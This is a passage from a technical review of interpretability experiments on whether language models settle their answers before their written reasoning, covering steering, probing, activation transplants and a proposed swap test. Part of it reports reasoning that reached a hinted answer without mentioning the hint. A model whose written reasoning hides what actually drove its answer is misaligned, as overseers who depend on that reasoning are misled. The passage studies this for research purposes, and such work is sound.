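Steering did no better than chance, but copying the whole state had a fairly specific effect. When copying changed the model's move, the new move was the intended one 83% of the time (20.8 out of 25.0). If copying had merely disturbed the model, the changes should have been spread over the three other moves, and about a third would have matched the intended one. These activations therefore carry some information about the move, and the model uses it at least some of the time.

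### Why a failed edit proves little

Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information even though their edits failed. They tested only certain layers, directions and parts of the activations. They also knew of no direction that reliably changes this model's moves, so they could not check whether their method would have detected a real effect.

There are other reasons why the edits might have failed. The researchers could read well from these activations how strongly the model favoured one move over the others, but not which move it favoured, so editing them would not necessarily change the move. The edits also left the rest of the reasoning intact, often more than a thousand tokens, and the model could still use it. A transplanted text replaces the reasoning at every layer, so it is not surprising that it had more influence than a change to 12 tokens.

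An edit can also fail because the researcher has found a poor direction. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained directions that, when added at a single token, make a model respond more safely to harmful requests. The direction trained for the fourth token of the reasoning had almost no effect there, but the direction trained for the third token worked well at the fourth. Someone who had tried only the direction trained for the fourth token would have wrongly concluded that this token didn't matter.

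### A lag over the course of training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared how well researchers can read and change a signal at different stages of a model's training. Xun used the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The tests covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages between step 1,000 and step 143,000, where a step is one update to the model's weights.

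On four kinds of simple task, probes predicted the target with an AUC of at least 0.99 from training step 1,000 onwards, at every model size. The models took much longer to use this information in their answers. The 12-billion-parameter model's output was barely better than chance at step 1,000 (an AUC of 0.52) and reached an AUC of 0.91 only at step 143,000.

Xun then pushed each model in the direction of its probe's weights and measured how much the score of the correct token rose relative to its closest rival. For comparison, Xun pushed in random directions of the same length at the same place. An effect fell inside the "null band" if it was within two standard deviations of the average effect of the random pushes:

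z = (effect of the push − average effect of random pushes) / standard deviation of the random effects

Of the 48 combinations of size and stage, 43 were inside the band. Four of the other five were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only helpful effect was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 would fall outside the band by chance.

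The lag in the title occurs over thousands of updates to a model's weights during training, not between the start of a reply and the answer. The study therefore can't show whether a model decides early or late in its reasoning. The pushes still had no detectable effect at any size at the end of training, although "lag" suggests that they eventually worked.

An AUC of 0.99 so early in training may also be due more to the prompts than to the models, since even an untrained network preserves information about which words a prompt contains. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of another model, OLMo 2. The results were similar but weaker, and Xun rated the replication as weak under rules set in advance.

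The pushes may have failed because the best direction for reading a signal can be a bad direction for changing it. Suppose the first number in an activation contains a signal plus some noise, and the second contains only that noise. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the "yes" and "no" activations differ on average only in the first number, so pushing along (1, −1) also changes a number that has nothing to do with the answer.

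Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured this mismatch for their own probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The typical similarity between a probe's weights and the direction in which the two groups of activations differed was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. If Xun's probes were similar, pushing along their weights was a weak test. Xun varied the strength of the push, but that would not have corrected its direction.

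### Moving activations from reasoning into a direct answer

In their main experiment, published in November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether activations from a model's reasoning can help it answer without reasoning. The experiment builds on *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), which found that activations from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer could still lead to the right one.

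The new study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions across 25 tasks. For each question, one prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another for the answer alone. The researchers saved the activations at every token of the reasoning and copied them, one token at a time, to the end of the second prompt. On average, 17% of the copied activations led to the correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Both figures are lower than the models' accuracy on the second prompt without copying (46% and 52%), so most of the copied activations were unhelpful or harmful.

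For each question, the researchers then averaged the activations that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They turned the last activation of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length. They did this once, before the model wrote anything.

| What the researchers did | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the answer alone | 46% | 52% |
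| Asked for step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Turned the activation towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Turned it towards the average of the activations that had failed | 9% | 16% |
| Turned it towards the average direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

A single change before the first word can strongly affect the answer. Making a similar change at every token reduced accuracy to 6% in both models, so continuous steering is a poor substitute for editing only the early signal.

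The researchers built each direction using the correct answer and activations from reasoning the model had already written, so the 85% and 86% do not show that the models had found the answers before reasoning. Llama's reasoning supplied about 185 activations per question. If a researcher tries them all on a multiple-choice question and keeps the ones that produce the right letter, some of the success comes from that selection.

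This explains less of the improvement on questions with numeric answers, which are hard to guess. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%. In one problem, Ali has 21 dollars and Leila gives him half of her 100. Llama's direct answer was 121. After the edit, it wrote out the correct calculation, 21 + 50 = 71. Here the edit seems to have led the model to calculate rather than giving it the answer directly.

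A single direction for each task would have been more practical, but it did not help. Trying to predict a question's direction from the direct prompt alone also left accuracy unchanged. The useful information may therefore arise only during reasoning, although a better prediction method might still find it in the prompt.

### A decisive test

A convincing test of an early decision would change only the early signal and trace its effect to the answer.

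1. Measure the signal at the last token of the prompt and how much it naturally varies between questions.
2. Change it at that token only, by no more than this natural variation, and leave every later token alone.
3. Repeat the experiment with control directions of the same length.
4. Generate many complete replies with and without each change.
5. Swap the reasoning texts between edited and unedited runs to see whether the effect passes through the text.

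Comparing two conditions requires many replies. If about half the replies are "yes", the typical error in the difference between the conditions is 10 percentage points with 50 replies per condition and 5 points with 200.

The swap in the last step separates two routes from the signal to the answer, one through the reasoning text and one that bypasses it. Suppose the edit raises the share of "yes" answers from 30% to 80%. The researchers then give the unedited model reasoning texts from the edited runs, cut off just before the answer, and give the edited model texts from the unedited runs. If the whole effect takes one route, the results will look like one of the last two columns.

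| Signal at the prompt | Reasoning text taken from | "Yes" answers if the effect passes through the text | "Yes" answers if it bypasses the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Unedited runs | 30% | 30% |
| Edited | Edited runs | 80% | 80% |
| Unedited | Edited runs | 80% | 30% |
| Edited | Unedited runs | 30% | 80% |

If the early signal affects the answer through the written reasoning, it biased that reasoning, which then produced the answer. If the effect bypasses the text, the written reasoning made little difference, as one would expect if the model had decided early. Even then, the signal might be a bias that strong contrary evidence could override, so the researchers would also have to insert such evidence and see whether the answer stayed the same.

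The texts for the swap must be sampled at random, regardless of the answer each run ended in. Macar and colleagues ran a similar test in which the early influence was a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They used 40 questions on which the hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model longer and longer parts of this text, and generated 100 replies from each point.

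The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biased many small steps in the reasoning, and that its effect persisted through the text. But they chose only texts that ended in the hinted answer, so some of the rise would probably have appeared without a hint. Transplanting unhinted texts that ended in the same wrong answers would have shown how much.

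Zhang and colleagues came closest to the full design in *REACT*. They added their safety direction once, at the third token of the reasoning, and then let the model continue freely. In a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, this raised the share of fully safe replies to 273 harmful requests from 29% to 82%, averaged over three rounds of replies. Adding a single fixed direction had a much larger effect at the second to sixth tokens than at the seventh to ninth.

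They then tested how the edit worked. When they kept the edit but forced the model to write the same next token as it would have without it, the benefit almost disappeared. Changing only that token, without the edit, gave about 98% of the benefit. The edit had therefore influenced hundreds of later words almost entirely by changing that one token.

This result may not apply to ordinary questions. The first few words can easily determine whether a model refuses a harmful request, but they seldom determine the answer to a maths problem. The researchers also trained the direction to change the model's behaviour, rather than finding it in ordinary runs.

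| Study | Where the edit took place | Later tokens left alone | Matched control | Repeated replies | Test of the route through the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Every token after the prompt | No | Random directions | No | Only by judging the text |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | The prompt and every later token | No | Unrelated direction | No | Only by judging the text |
| Okcu and colleagues | Last tokens before a forced answer | Yes | Random direction | No | No |
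| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Last token of the prompt | Yes | Activations that had failed | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (*REACT*) | Third token of the reasoning | Yes | Directions of equal length | Three rounds | Yes |

None of these studies meets all the conditions for a natural answer signal. Wu and colleagues' experiment on the choice of a tool met several of them, but their models did not reason first. The anachronism questions would suit an experiment that meets them all, since probes already predict those answers almost perfectly at the final colon. Researchers could add Cox and colleagues' direction there at a strength of 1 or less, with no steering afterwards.
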